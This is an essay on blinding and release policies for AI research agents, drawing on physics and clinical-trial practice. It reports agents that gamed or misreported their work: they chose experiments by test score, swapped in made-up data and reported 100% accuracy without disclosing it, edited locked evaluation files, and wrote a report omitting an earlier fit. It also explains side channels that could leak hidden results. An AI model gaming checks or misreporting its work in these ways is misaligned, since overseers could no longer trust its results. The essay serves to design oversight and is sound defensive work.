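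Dwork and colleagues cite proofs by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions from n examples. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on an adversary who knows the data's true distribution. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't give every entry a new score.

Ordinary researchers are rarely such adversaries. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies machine-learning research agents, cites evidence that reused benchmarks often overfit less than the worst-case theory predicts. However, *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models exploited their evaluation in a program search although nobody had asked them to. Past human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent's releases are safe, and the worst-case limits are the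 better guide when they are practical to apply.

### Telling two artificial worlds apart

Many releases are too complicated for a formula. An error log may depend on the hidden scores through a dozen programs, and nobody can easily calculate its mutual information with the outcome. The harness's designers can instead measure the leak by experiment:

1. Generate thousands of artificial experiments, half with the effect and half without it.
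2. Run the complete release process on each one and keep only what the agent would have received.
3. Train a classifier on some of these releases to guess which kind of experiment produced them.
4. Measure its accuracy on the releases it has not seen.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) analyses this kind of test. If the releases from the two worlds follow the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%. Accuracy reliably above 50% shows that the release carries information about the effect. A stricter test, suggested earlier for synthetic data, is to change the hidden scores and check whether the output changes at all. The classifier is more useful when some dependence is unavoidable and the designers want to know how much it matters.

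In the MicroBooNE-style histogram of 22 events, an excess would raise the share of events in the lower half from 50% to 60%. The best possible classifier could tell whether the excess was present about 68% of the time. A 10% slice of the data gives away more. If the effect would reach 5 sigma in the full data, a classifier could recognise it from the slice 79% of the time. No useful slice would pass a strict version of this test, which is another reason to leave the slice out of the final result.

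A test needs more releases to detect a smaller leak. By chance, the accuracy on n test releases varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) (*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, 2022). The middle column below gives the number of test releases needed for a 90% chance of detecting a leak at the 5% significance level. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) gives the stricter rule that the 95% confidence intervals around chance and around the measured accuracy must not overlap.

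| True accuracy of the classifier | Releases for a 90% chance of detection | Releases under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 210 | 380 |
| 55% | 850 | 1,530 |
| 51% | 21,400 | 38,400 |

The releases used for training are in addition to these, because accuracy on them is worthless as evidence. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that with enough variables, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on its training data even with shuffled labels.

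Statisticians have other reservations about such tests. Simple classifiers miss complicated patterns, and flexible ones need more training data. Counting only right and wrong guesses also ignores how confident the classifier was, which reduces the test's power. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) finds that for one simple classifier and bell-curve data, this loss of power is at most a constant factor. These problems matter most when data are scarce, but the experiments here are artificial, so their designers can usually generate more.

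A good result shows only that this classifier found no leak in these artificial experiments. If the new training method takes twice as long but the simulation gives both methods the same running time, the test will not detect that the actual times identify the method. The designers should also give the classifier the whole series of releases, including the answers to an agent's own questions, because a combination of releases may reveal the outcome even if each one passes the test.

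The accuracy also depends on which worlds are compared. Suppose the harness releases the spread of all twenty scores. Comparing worlds where the new method is 3 points better with worlds where it is 3 points worse gives an accuracy of 50%, because the spread is the same in both. Comparing worlds where it is 3 points better with worlds where there is no difference gives about 98%. Designers therefore need to test separately whether a release reveals the size of the effect and whether it reveals the direction.

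Rare leaks are the hardest to find. If a harness reveals everything in 2% of experiments and nothing in the rest, the classifier's overall accuracy is only 51%, and detecting the leak from that figure takes more than 20,000 releases. Checking the classifier's most confident guesses takes far fewer. Among 1,000 test releases, about 20 would contain the full answer, and a classifier that had learned to recognise them would get all 20 right. The probability of doing so by guessing is about one in a million.

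## What changes when the analyst is a software agent

All of these limits work only if the agent sees nothing but what the harness returns. Counting bits is pointless if the agent can open the hidden data itself, so an automated analysis needs a way to block that access.

### Blinding in Just Furnish Context

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney et al., 2026) describes Just Furnish Context (JFC), a framework in which AI agents carry out whole particle-physics analyses under a blinding protocol modelled on those of large experiments. A person writes a short prompt that names the quantity to measure and the location of the data. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then choose the event selection, estimate the backgrounds, fit the data and write the report in roughly ten hours. JFC's developers, physicists at MIT and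 CERN, tried it on public data from CMS and from ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's earlier electron–positron collider.

An orchestrator agent assigns the work to subagents, and reviewer agents must approve each phase before the next one begins.

| Phase | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Survey published analyses; choose the signal region and the variable to hide |
| Exploration | Check data quality and rank variables |
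| Processing | Build the selection and control regions; run closure tests |
| Expected results | Fit Asimov datasets and recover injected signals |
| Partial unblinding | Run the full analysis on a random 10% of the signal region |
| Human decision | Wait for a person to approve, request changes or stop |
| Full unblinding | Run the analysis on all the data |

At the human decision, the orchestrator presents a checklist with seven conditions:

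1. The background model passes its closure tests in every validation region.
2. The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
3. The expected results make physical sense.
4. The fit recovers injected signals.
5. The 10% sample shows nothing strange.
6. The reviewer agents have no unresolved objections.
7. The draft report is ready to publish, apart from the final numbers.

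This is close to what a careful collaboration would do, but the agents that write the tests and the agents that review them all run on the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes. JFC also keeps the 10% sample in the final result. A sample that small usually reveals little about the outcome, but it reveals more when most of the uncertainty is systematic, because a systematic error shifts the sample and the full data together.

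### A rule the agents are told to follow

The agents that plan the analysis also set the boundary of the hidden region, as human physicists do. In MEG, once physicists had set the boundary, the software moved the hidden events where nobody could open them. JFC instead gives all its agents a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved."

Moreno and colleagues also report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, the text a model works from. For example, one agent kept using fixed font sizes in its plots after they had told it not to. JFC has a program that checks every plot for fixed font sizes, but the paper describes none that checks whether an agent has read the signal region.

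The paper does not describe any technical barrier, such as file permissions, encryption or separate storage. It calls the toolkit largely a set of structured prompts and guidance. The framework is public on the project's GitHub page, JFC-MIT. According to the paper, it includes a methodology document, conventions, agent profiles and the orchestrator's prompts, all of which are text for the model to read. As described, even the stop before full unblinding depends on the orchestrator, which is itself an agent.

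JFC reduces the risk of an instruction being buried in a long context, because each subagent starts with no memory of earlier work and receives only the documents for its own task. Moreno and colleagues report no case of an agent opening the signal region early. But small risks add up over a long analysis. If an analysis takes 200 subagent runs, and each has a one in a thousand chance of reading the hidden data, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%. JFC's log records decisions, verdicts and failed approaches, but a breach might appear only in a log of every file opened.

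cybertronai's *Agent Infrastructure* describes another research agent for which a written rule was not enough. Some files were marked as locked, but nothing enforced the lock, and the agent sometimes edited them. This broke the separation between the agent's work and the metric used to judge it, so the developers added a program that blocks such edits.

JFC could have used a similar barrier. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to a design document from the software project Apache Magpie, Claude Code can confine the commands an agent runs to permitted folders. The operating system enforces the limit, so a command that tries to reach a hidden file gets an error, as if the file did not exist. A harness also has to block the agent's other routes to the data, including its built-in tools for reading files. For JFC these routes included the internet, because anyone can download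 the CMS and ALEPH data from a public website.

### A Higgs result that changed after unblinding

One of JFC's analyses measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau leptons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. The result was the signal strength, the measured rate divided by the rate that the Standard Model predicts. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and 0 means that the data contain no such decays. The agents used CMS collisions from 2012 and selected 27,240 events, nearly all of them background.

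The first unblinded fit gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. Moreno and colleagues trace the low value to the background from pairs of top quarks. The agent had taken the rate of this background from simulation and given it an arbitrary uncertainty of 35%. It had also measured the rate in control regions, where it required a jet from a bottom quark, but had not used that measurement in the fit. When the agent added it, the fitted top-quark rate was 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulated one, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13. CMS's published value for this type of decay is 1.01 ± 0.41.

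There is a good case that this correction was sound. Control regions are open to a blinded analyst, and the agent had already made the measurement. A rate measured to 12% is better than a guess with a 35% uncertainty, and reviewers would have asked for it whatever the signal strength had been. The agent also could not choose the direction of the change, because the control data determined the top-quark rate. Moreno and colleagues report both values.

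The objection is that the agent made the correction after seeing a disappointing answer. The first value was only 0.55 standard deviations below 1. Chance alone would produce a value at least that low 29% of the time, so the value was no reason to look for a fault. If the first fit had given 1.20, the agent might never have noticed that a measurement was missing. Klein and Roodman warn about this habit of checking only until the answer looks right.

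JFC's design may encourage an agent to question surprising values more than expected ones. In the last phase of the analysis, the agent must check that the full result is consistent with the one expected from the Asimov datasets.

The agent could also have found the omission while it was still blind. Top-quark pairs make up 56% to 80% of the control regions, so if the true rate is 35% below the simulation, the total counts there should fall roughly 20% to 30% short. JFC's automatic check accepts any ratio of data to simulation between 0.5 and 2 in a control region, so it would not have flagged this shortfall. The seven-item checklist has no item for checking that every available measurement is in the fit, and a person approved the unblinding.

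The size of the change raises another question. The new measurement reduced the uncertainty from 1.20 to 1.13, so the poorly known top-quark rate had been contributing about

√(1.20² − 1.13²) ≈ 0.40.

This is roughly how far the signal strength should move if the top-quark rate changes by its old uncertainty of 35%, and the rate did change by almost exactly that much. The signal strength moved by 0.86, about twice as far. A fit with some twenty uncertain quantities doesn't have to respond in proportion, so the larger shift doesn't show that anything else changed. But a reviewer should ask for a complete list of the differences between the two fits.

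The correction was right, and 1.20 is the better estimate. However, it is not a blind result, so any report of it has to disclose the change. The main paper does this, but the journal-style letter that an agent wrote about the same analysis gives only 1.20 and never mentions the earlier fit. The difference between the two values matters little here because both are compatible with 0 and with 1. In a more precise measurement, a correction made in the same way could change whether the result counts as a discovery.

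With a software analyst, someone can test whether the result prompted the correction by starting fresh copies of the agent from the files as they stood before unblinding. They could tell one group of copies that the first fit gave 0.34 and another that it gave 1.20, then count how many in each add the control regions. If both groups add them equally often, the low value was probably not the reason. A third group, given no result, would show how often the agent finds the omission while blind.

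### Tests that cannot fail and runs that are easy to repeat

The agent's first goodness-of-fit test in the Higgs analysis also contained a mistake, which made every fit look nearly perfect, with a p-value of about 0.99. After the agent replaced it with a standard test, the p-value was 0.065, a narrow pass. A checklist that relied on the first test would have let any analysis through. A harness can guard against this by running each of the agent's tests on data with a deliberate fault and rejecting any test that the data still passes.

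Moreno and colleagues also ran the same Higgs prompt on agents using two other models. The runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave values near or somewhat above 1. The run with Claude Fable 5 gave a slightly negative value, though still within about one standard deviation of 1. All three runs used the same collisions, so the differences came from how the agents analysed them, not from chance variation between datasets. One run per model is too few to tell how much of the spread is due to the models, because the same prompt can lead a single model to markedly different strategies.

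Someone with an agent can repeat a ten-hour analysis every night and report the run they prefer. This risk hardly exists with human analysts, because a physics group rarely repeats a three-year analysis when it dislikes the answer. Choosing a run this way biases the reported result even if every run is perfectly blind. The harness therefore has to record all the runs, including abandoned ones, and someone has to decide beforehand which run will count.

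### Answers the agent already knows

An agent may be able to find the answer elsewhere even when the data are hidden. A language model may have learned a published result during training. It may also read the result while planning, because the papers that explain which cuts to use often report the final numbers too. JFC's agents, for example, surveyed two or three published analyses at the start, and for the ALEPH measurements they could also search a collection of the experiment's own papers.

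JFC's results offer a weak test of whether this influenced the agents. Moreno and colleagues compare nine measured quantities with reference values. One, the width of the Z boson, came out 3.4 standard deviations too low. The agent attributed this in its report to an imperfect correction for events lost in the selection, and the value stayed in the paper. An agent that was tuning its results to the literature would probably have removed the discrepancy. The other eight have a chi-squared of 4.4. Independent measurements would give a value that low or lower about 18% of the time, so this is not clear evidence that the results were biased towards the published values. The test is weak because the agents' uncertainties are mostly much larger than the published ones, and some of the measurements share data with the originals.

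In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat a published simulation study for CEPC, a planned electron–positron collider. The study calculates a quantity called I₃ from the decay angles of two Z bosons to test whether the pair is entangled. The researchers told the agent not to consult the published values or use them as targets, but nothing prevented it from doing so, and one of its first tasks was to inspect a local copy of the published paper. They therefore call their study "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded".

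The researchers froze the definition of I₃, the selection thresholds, the random seeds and the method for calculating uncertainties before comparing the results with the published ones. The agent's values agreed with all four published values to within about 2%, and nobody adjusted the analysis afterwards. This agreement shows that the agent could carry out the calculation, but not that it ignored the published values, because an agent that had tuned its work to them would agree just as well.

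Two other rules in the study offer better protection because they work even if the agent remembers the published answer. The agent had to justify the normalisation of I₃ from first principles and prove it with closure tests, so it could not simply rescale its result to match the paper. It also needed a person's permission to change the frozen analysis.

To find out whether a remembered answer influences an agent, researchers can change the true answer. For example, they could secretly alter the simulation so that the correct I₃ is 10% higher than the published value, then see whether the agent reports the new value or something closer to the old one. MicroBooNE similarly tested its analysis on fake data that contradicted its simulation. For a real measurement, the harness can add a secret offset to the result, as KTeV did. An agent that knows the published value could then estimate the offset,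 but it could not tell whether its own result was slightly above or below that value, so it could not adjust its analysis to match the published value.

Published results can also influence an agent before it has any results of its own. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that produce research papers without human help. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. In this task, a program must work out the hidden rule that decides which strings of coloured shapes are accepted. They gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four for its experiments.

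When The AI Scientist v2 saw no earlier scores, it chose datasets about equally from all five levels of difficulty, with 18% of its choices from the easiest level. That share rose to 47% when the researchers listed the best previous score for each dataset. The scores had little effect on Agent Laboratory, which took the first four datasets on the list in about 80% of its runs, whether or not scores were shown. A harness could have prevented the change in The AI Scientist v2's choices by withholding the earlier scores until the agent had chosen its datasets.

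### Agents that choose results by test score

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one set of examples, compare versions on a second, called the validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues' main finding is that both systems also had access to the test scores when choosing which of their experiments to develop or report.

To find out whether test scores influenced the system's choices, the researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the original version, the same experiment had the best training, validation and test scores. In the altered version, the researchers reversed the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both versions. The researchers ran the selection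 step ten times per project in each version, for 200 choices per version.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

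When the scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory changed in the same direction, but by less. The paper's p-values are too small because they treat ten repeats of the same project as independent, but the change in The AI Scientist v2 is large enough to be clear without a precise p-value.

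The same systems did not seek out test data. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. This limited the expected score of any legitimate method to 80% or 70%, respectively, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test set. The researchers found no such case in 20 runs of each system. The systems misused test scores only where their own software supplied them. An instruction to ignore the scores might help, but not passing them to the selection step is simpler and safer.

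In the same experiment, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data in five runs with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and it reported 100% accuracy in three of them. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. The reasons recorded in its logs were faster training and quick prototyping. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the substitution, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out as well. A harness can rule out such substitutions by itself scoring the agent's finished program on the original test data.

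The evidence on metrics is less clear. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid accuracy measures and added errors to the test data that lowered one more than the other. They found no sign that either system deliberately reported the more flattering measure. When the errors lowered the first-listed measure more, Agent Laboratory still reported only that measure in all ten runs. With the order switched, it usually reported both, but in three of twenty runs it reported only the second measure, which was the more flattering one each time. Three runs are too few to draw a conclusion, since all three would favor the flattering measure by chance about one time in ten. If the harness fixes the main measure in advance, the system cannot choose it after seeing the results.

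### Auditing after the fact

One option is to let agents work freely and check for misconduct afterwards. Luo and colleagues tested this with a language model that judged whether a project contained one of four faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Logs are therefore worth keeping, and the researchers recommend that journals require them for AI-generated papers.

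But an audit of this quality can't replace a barrier. When the fault was choosing results by test score, the auditor with full access flagged 67% of the projects that had it and 27% of the sound ones. If 10 projects in 100 had this fault, the auditor would flag about 7 of them along with 24 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. It would also miss anything that left no trace in the logs.

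### What the harness has to enforce

An instruction is enough when someone can notice a breach and undo it. If an agent uses the wrong font size in a plot, a program can detect the error and the agent can redraw the plot. If the agent reads the blinded outcome, the breach is much harder to notice, because the agent's later choices may all look reasonable.

Unblinding is also hard to undo, though less so for a software agent than for a physicist, who can't forget a result. A harness can delete the agent's session and start a new one from files written before the leak. But JFC's subagents can read a shared log of failed approaches, and one line about the result in that log could unblind every later subagent. Restarting also helps only if someone knows about the leak, and it doesn't remove answers the model learned in training. The harness therefore has to block access to the hidden data and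 record every attempt to reach it.

The harness also has to hold the agent to its frozen analysis. It should store that analysis, run it on the hidden data and save the first result where the agent can't change it. In the Higgs analysis, this would have kept 0.34 permanently on record as the blind result, with 1.20 beside it as a later correction. The harness should also keep the list of runs, store the original test data and main measure, and control what information the selection step receives, because the agents in these studies went wrong on several of these points without any apparent intent to deceive.

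Instructions suit choices that a reviewer can judge from the written analysis, such as which background method to use, which uncertainties to include and how to explain a cut. They are also the only direct protection against answers the model learned in training, since no harness can remove them. For this purpose, the instruction should require a reason for each choice that doesn't depend on the published answer, as Gao and colleagues did for the normalisation of I₃, because a reviewer can check the reason but nobody can check whether the agent ignored the answer.

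## Writing a release policy for an automated experiment

A harness can enforce only a policy that someone has written down. Suppose a research agent has to find out whether training method B beats an older method, A. It trains 20 models with each method and tests all 40 on the same 2,000 questions, which were held out from training. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Within each method, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

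### The outcome and everything that determines it

The outcome is B's average score minus A's, and its standard error is √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 points. The experiment's designers also decide what counts as a win for B, such as a difference that would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

They then list everything the agent could use to work out the outcome. This includes the 40 scores, any scores on other questions from the same source, and the models' answers, which the agent could mark itself. It also includes the trained models, because an agent that finds a copy of the test online can run them on it again.

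The outcome also depends on how the analysis treats failed runs. If four of B's runs crash, and they are the four that would have scored lowest, leaving them out raises B's average by about 0.35 points, which is more than the standard error. Trial statisticians face this problem with patients who turn out not to meet a trial's entry criteria. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, says that excluding such patients cannot cause bias if four conditions hold:

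- The criterion concerns something measured before the random assignment to treatments.
- Detecting a violation requires no judgement.
- All patients get the same scrutiny.
- Everyone found to violate the criterion is excluded.

A run assigned to a machine that already had a faulty disk could meet these conditions, but a run whose training diverged could not, because the method may have caused the failure. The designers might give a diverged run the score of its last saved model.

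### Nine requests

The table lists what the agent is likely to ask for before commitment.

| Request | Similar practice in physics | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in its code | Low-level detector checks | Coarsen to error type and line number | Full messages may quote a score |
| Completed runs for each method | Lists of usable data-taking periods | Release the total, delay the split | B may fail more often because it is worse |
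| Training curves | Events just outside the box | Release A's, delay B's | Training loss may follow the test score |
| Baseline scores | Control region | Release, from earlier runs of A if possible | They show the noise without involving B |
| Pooled scores | BaBar's combined decay times | Withhold | With the baseline scores, they reveal B's average |
| Scores on unrelated tasks | Validation region | Release scores from before training, delay the rest | Early differences can only be faults |
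| Synthetic runs | Simulation | Release | Nobody used hidden scores to make them |
| A few opened runs | Prescaled subsample | Coarsen to ten answers from one extra run of each method | They show formatting faults but not the difference |
| Pass or fail check of its code | Closure test | Release on synthetic runs, limit to three tries on hidden runs | Each verdict on hidden runs may reveal something |

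An error message such as "cannot convert '73.2%' to a number" reveals a score. If the harness shortens these messages, the agent loses little, because it can test the same code on synthetic runs and read the full error there.

The agent can use the total number of failed runs to check whether its restart code works. How those failures split between the methods may itself be a result. If six runs fail and all six used B, chance alone would produce that pattern only about 1 time in 100.

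It is hard to find a task that B cannot affect, because a method that helps a model learn chemistry may also help it learn French. But if all 40 runs start from copies of one model, their scores before training should match on every task. A mismatch means at least one run loaded the wrong file.

Opening even a few complete runs would reveal too much. If B is 2 points better, two runs of each method would show B ahead 98% of the time. Releasing ten answers from one extra run of each method is much safer. With ten questions, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 20 points, so the better method would come out ahead only slightly more than half the time. The agent could still see that B's models write "Option C" where the scoring program is written to match "C". The extra runs do not count towards the result.

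For the code check, the harness reports only whether the agent's program runs to the end on the hidden data. If the agent gets three tries and stops at the first pass, there are four possible histories. By the counting bound, dividing the 2.5% threshold by four, to about 0.6%, covers the worst case. B would then need a lead of about 0.79 points instead of 0.62.

### What the pooled scores reveal

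An agent that knows A's average can calculate B's from the pooled average. If A's 20 runs average 71 and all 40 runs average 72, B's 20 runs must average 73. Taking the baseline scores from earlier runs of A would make this calculation less exact, but the agent would still know the difference between A and B to within about 0.6 points.

Earlier runs are still a better source of baseline scores than the runs in this experiment. Suppose the agent knows from many earlier runs that A averages 71.3, and sees that A's 20 runs in this experiment average 71.0. Even if B is no better than A, the agent can expect the comparison to favour B by 0.3 points, almost one standard error.

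The spread of the pooled scores also contains information about the difference, but chance can hide it. Maeda, Hattori and Friede (2026), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation*, give the expected pooled variance for n_A and n_B results, n in total, with variance σ² within each arm and a true difference Δ:

$$E[S^2] = \sigma^2 + \frac{n_A n_B}{n(n-1)}\Delta^2.$$

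When the two arms are the same size, the difference between their means adds about a quarter of its square to the pooled variance. If the standard deviation within each arm is 1 and B is 0.5 points better, that adds about 0.25/4 = 0.0625. But the pooled variance also fluctuates by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(2/(n−1)) for n pooled observations.

| Runs in total | Added by the difference | Chance fluctuation | Ratio |
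|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.064 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 2.8 |

With 4,000 runs, but not with 40, the agent can detect a 0.5-point difference between the arms' averages from the pooled variance, provided that it knows the variance within each arm. If it assumes that B's standard deviation is 1 when it is really 1.1, the pooled variance will be 0.105 higher than it expects even if the averages are equal, and the agent would mistake this excess for a difference between them.

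The order of the runs can remove that protection. Suppose the harness starts the runs in pairs, one of method A and one of method B, and lists the unlabelled scores in that order. The difference between the methods then adds the same amount to every pair's total, so it doesn't affect how much the totals vary. Half the variance of the totals is therefore the average variance within the arms. *Sample size re-estimation incorporating prior information on a nuisance parameter* (2017) describes an estimator of this kind, which Xing and Ganju designed for blinded trials. An agent could subtract that estimate from the pooled variance to find a quarter of the squared difference between the methods. Shuffling the list prevents this.

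A larger difference is visible in the pooled variance even with few runs. If B is 2 points better, the pooled variance of 40 runs rises by about 1.03, or 4.5 times the chance fluctuation. Since the designers don't know how large the difference will be, the harness should withhold the pooled spread as well as the pooled average.

### How clinical trials use pooled data

Trial statisticians do use the pooled variance, because a trial needs more patients if their results vary more than expected. According to Maeda and colleagues, Gould and Shih proposed in 1992 to estimate the variance from all patients together, so that nobody has to know who received which treatment. For two equal arms, the total number of patients needed is

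$$N = \frac{4(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 S^2}{\delta^2},$$

where S² is the pooled variance and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a false-positive rate of 2.5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

In the training experiment, 40 runs are enough to detect a difference of 0.89 points if S² is 1, but the formula gives 60 if S² turns out to be 1.5. The pooled variance overstates the variance within the arms, so the formula gives about eight runs too many if B really is 0.89 points better. Maeda and colleagues consider this margin useful but possibly too small, because some trials estimate the variance from very few patients. One of their examples used 12, and an estimate from that many is typically off by about 40%. They propose replacing S² with an upper confidence limit.

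Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, accept that the established blinded methods leave the false-positive rate essentially unchanged. They stress that this holds only if the rule for changing the sample size is planned in advance, binding and fully algorithmic. Someone who chooses the sample size after seeing unblinded results can raise the rate from 2.5% to as much as 6.2%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that uncontrolled changes based on unblinded data may double the false-positive rate.

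A harness can meet those conditions by applying the formula itself and starting the same number of extra runs for each method. The agent can write its analysis without knowing the new total, so the harness can hide that total until the agent commits.

The formula is sensitive to outliers. One broken run with a score of 60, 12 points below the rest, adds about 12²/40 = 3.6 to the pooled variance, which would more than quadruple the number of runs. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (2026) reports a milder example in a reanalysis of a completed trial. With only 5 or 10 patients per group, the usual blinded estimate led to a substantially larger trial than an estimate designed to resist extreme values, and the gap was smaller with 50 per group. The harness should either use a resistant estimate or apply the rule for failed runs before calculating S².

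### Blind review of the data

Blinded statisticians may also change the analysis. ICH E9 describes a "blind review" after the last patient's last observation and before anyone opens the treatment labels. The statisticians use it to decide which patients and data to exclude, how to define outliers, whether to transform a variable and which kind of test to use. The FDA guideline requires a formal record of when they finalised the plan and when someone later broke the blind. Changes to the plan's main features also require an amendment to the trial protocol.

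Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, explain when such changes are safe and recommend a permutation test. In the training experiment, the harness would keep the 40 scores fixed, randomly reassign the labels A and B thousands of times, and calculate the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than at least 97.5% of the shuffled ones, B wins. If the methods are equivalent, the real labels are no different from any other random assignment. The agent can therefore look at the unlabelled scores, notice outliers and switch to a rank-based test without raising the false-positive rate.

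The guarantee holds only if the treatment affects none of the data the analyst looked at. In Posch and Proschan's counterexample, an investigator looks at deaths, serious AIDS events and the level of the experimental drug in each patient's blood. The drug level reveals who received the treatment, so the investigator can choose whichever of the other two outcomes favours it. The permutation test then shows only that the treatment affected at least one of the three measurements, which was already clear from the drug levels.

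Summary numbers can cause the same problem. The investigator could learn which outcome favours the drug from the correlation between drug level and each outcome, without seeing any patient's record. Similarly, if B takes much longer to train than A, the correlation between running time and score reveals the result. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each arm, a correlation of 0.71 means B scores about 2 points better.

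A harness could follow the clinical model by releasing all 40 scores without labels and withholding the baseline scores. The policy in the table is better for this experiment, because a large difference between the methods would show in the spread of the pooled scores, and because the agent can debug its code more easily on runs whose method it knows. Developers usually have earlier runs of an older method that they can release without using data from the experiment. The permutation test is still a good choice for the final analysis, but Posch and Proschan caution that it doesn't remove bias from the estimated size of an effect, and that a result is never as convincing after unplanned changes.

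### Indirect channels

The harness may also reveal the outcome through records that nobody thinks of as results. ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from two drug-industry groups, lists records that can break a trial's blind, including the randomisation file, manufacturing records for the drug, and reports from the software that manages treatment assignments. The guide says those reports may be a common source of unblinding, because people email them to the wrong recipients or have access to them when they shouldn't.

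Żebrowska and colleagues calculate how much damage such a record could do. In their example, based on a trial of the multiple sclerosis drug fingolimod, investigators see every patient's results without treatment labels, along with counts of lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell that the drug reduces. The two groups' average counts are about four standard deviations apart, so a cutoff halfway between them would identify the treatment of about 98% of patients. Investigators who exploited this in the most harmful way when choosing the trial's final size could raise the false-positive rate from 2.5% to between 5.4% and 5.9%, almost as high as if they had the labels. Limiting how far they could change the trial's size reduced the rate to about 3.5%.

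Running times would identify the methods just as well if A takes 10 hours, B takes 10 hours 40 minutes, and runs of the same method vary by about 10 minutes. Rounding to the nearest hour would not help, because most of A's times would round to 10 and most of B's to 11. Under the policy in the table, identifying the methods is harmless by itself because the agent sees none of B's scores. But if training stops when a model stops improving, the running time may also indicate how well the model learned. The harness should then report only the total time for all 40 runs.

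File sizes can reveal even more. Suppose the scoring program writes a 200-byte line for each wrong answer. A model that scores 71% gets 580 questions wrong and produces a file of 116,000 bytes, while one that scores 73% produces a file of 108,000 bytes. An agent that can list the folder can calculate every score without opening a file. The harness can prevent this by keeping the files in a folder that the agent cannot list.

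Training logs often include lines such as "new best score, saving model", and the number and timing of those lines show how a run is going. The harness should include only messages on a permitted list in the agent's log. Deleting revealing lines from the full log is riskier, because a software update may add a new kind of message that nobody has blocked.

Memory shared between agents, such as JFC's log of failed approaches, can also leak hidden results. If an agent with full access to the results repairs the scoring program and leaves a note such as "B's runs look healthy now", it could unblind every agent that reads the note. ICH E9 bars statisticians who have worked on an unblinded interim analysis from taking part in the blind review or changing the analysis plan. The equivalent rule for a harness bars any agent that has seen hidden data from writing to memory that a blinded agent can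 read.

### The cost of withholding too much

A policy that withholds everything would prevent leaks, but the agent would find some faults only after opening the results. If nobody looks at B's answers beforehand, a formatting fault could go unnoticed and give B an average of 4% against A's 71%. The agent could correct the scoring program in minutes, but the corrected comparison would no longer be blind. To get a blind result, the designers would have to train 40 new models.

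Klein and Roodman acknowledge that blinding can delay some checks until after the data are open, so they recommend keeping it as simple and narrow as possible. They say it slowed the physics experiments they describe only because people checked more carefully before unblinding. But they chose those experiments as examples of successful blinding, so other experiments may be delayed for other reasons.

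Withholding can also waste computing time. If B's configuration file contains an error that ruins training, a blinded agent may complete all 20 runs before anyone notices. A trial run of B adds one run and could save 20, so it is worth doing if the chance of such an error is above about 5%.

The harness can also include a counterpart to a clinical trial's data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees unblinded results while the trial is running. Under ICH E9, the investigators learn only whether the trial will continue, stop or change. A small program could fill the committee's role by stopping the experiment if B's first three runs all score below 30%. If the runs continue, the agent learns only that B has not failed badly, which it would have expected anyway.

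### Granting and recording further releases

No list will cover every request, so the policy needs a rule for new ones. Whoever decides, whether a person or a program outside the agent's control, should grant a further release only if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent has named the decision that depends on the answer and written down what it will do for each possible answer.
2. Synthetic data, or runs that don't count towards the result, cannot answer the question.
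3. The release does not change when someone alters the hidden scores. If it does change, the leak, combined with everything already released, stays below a limit set at the start.
4. The harness records the release before sending it.

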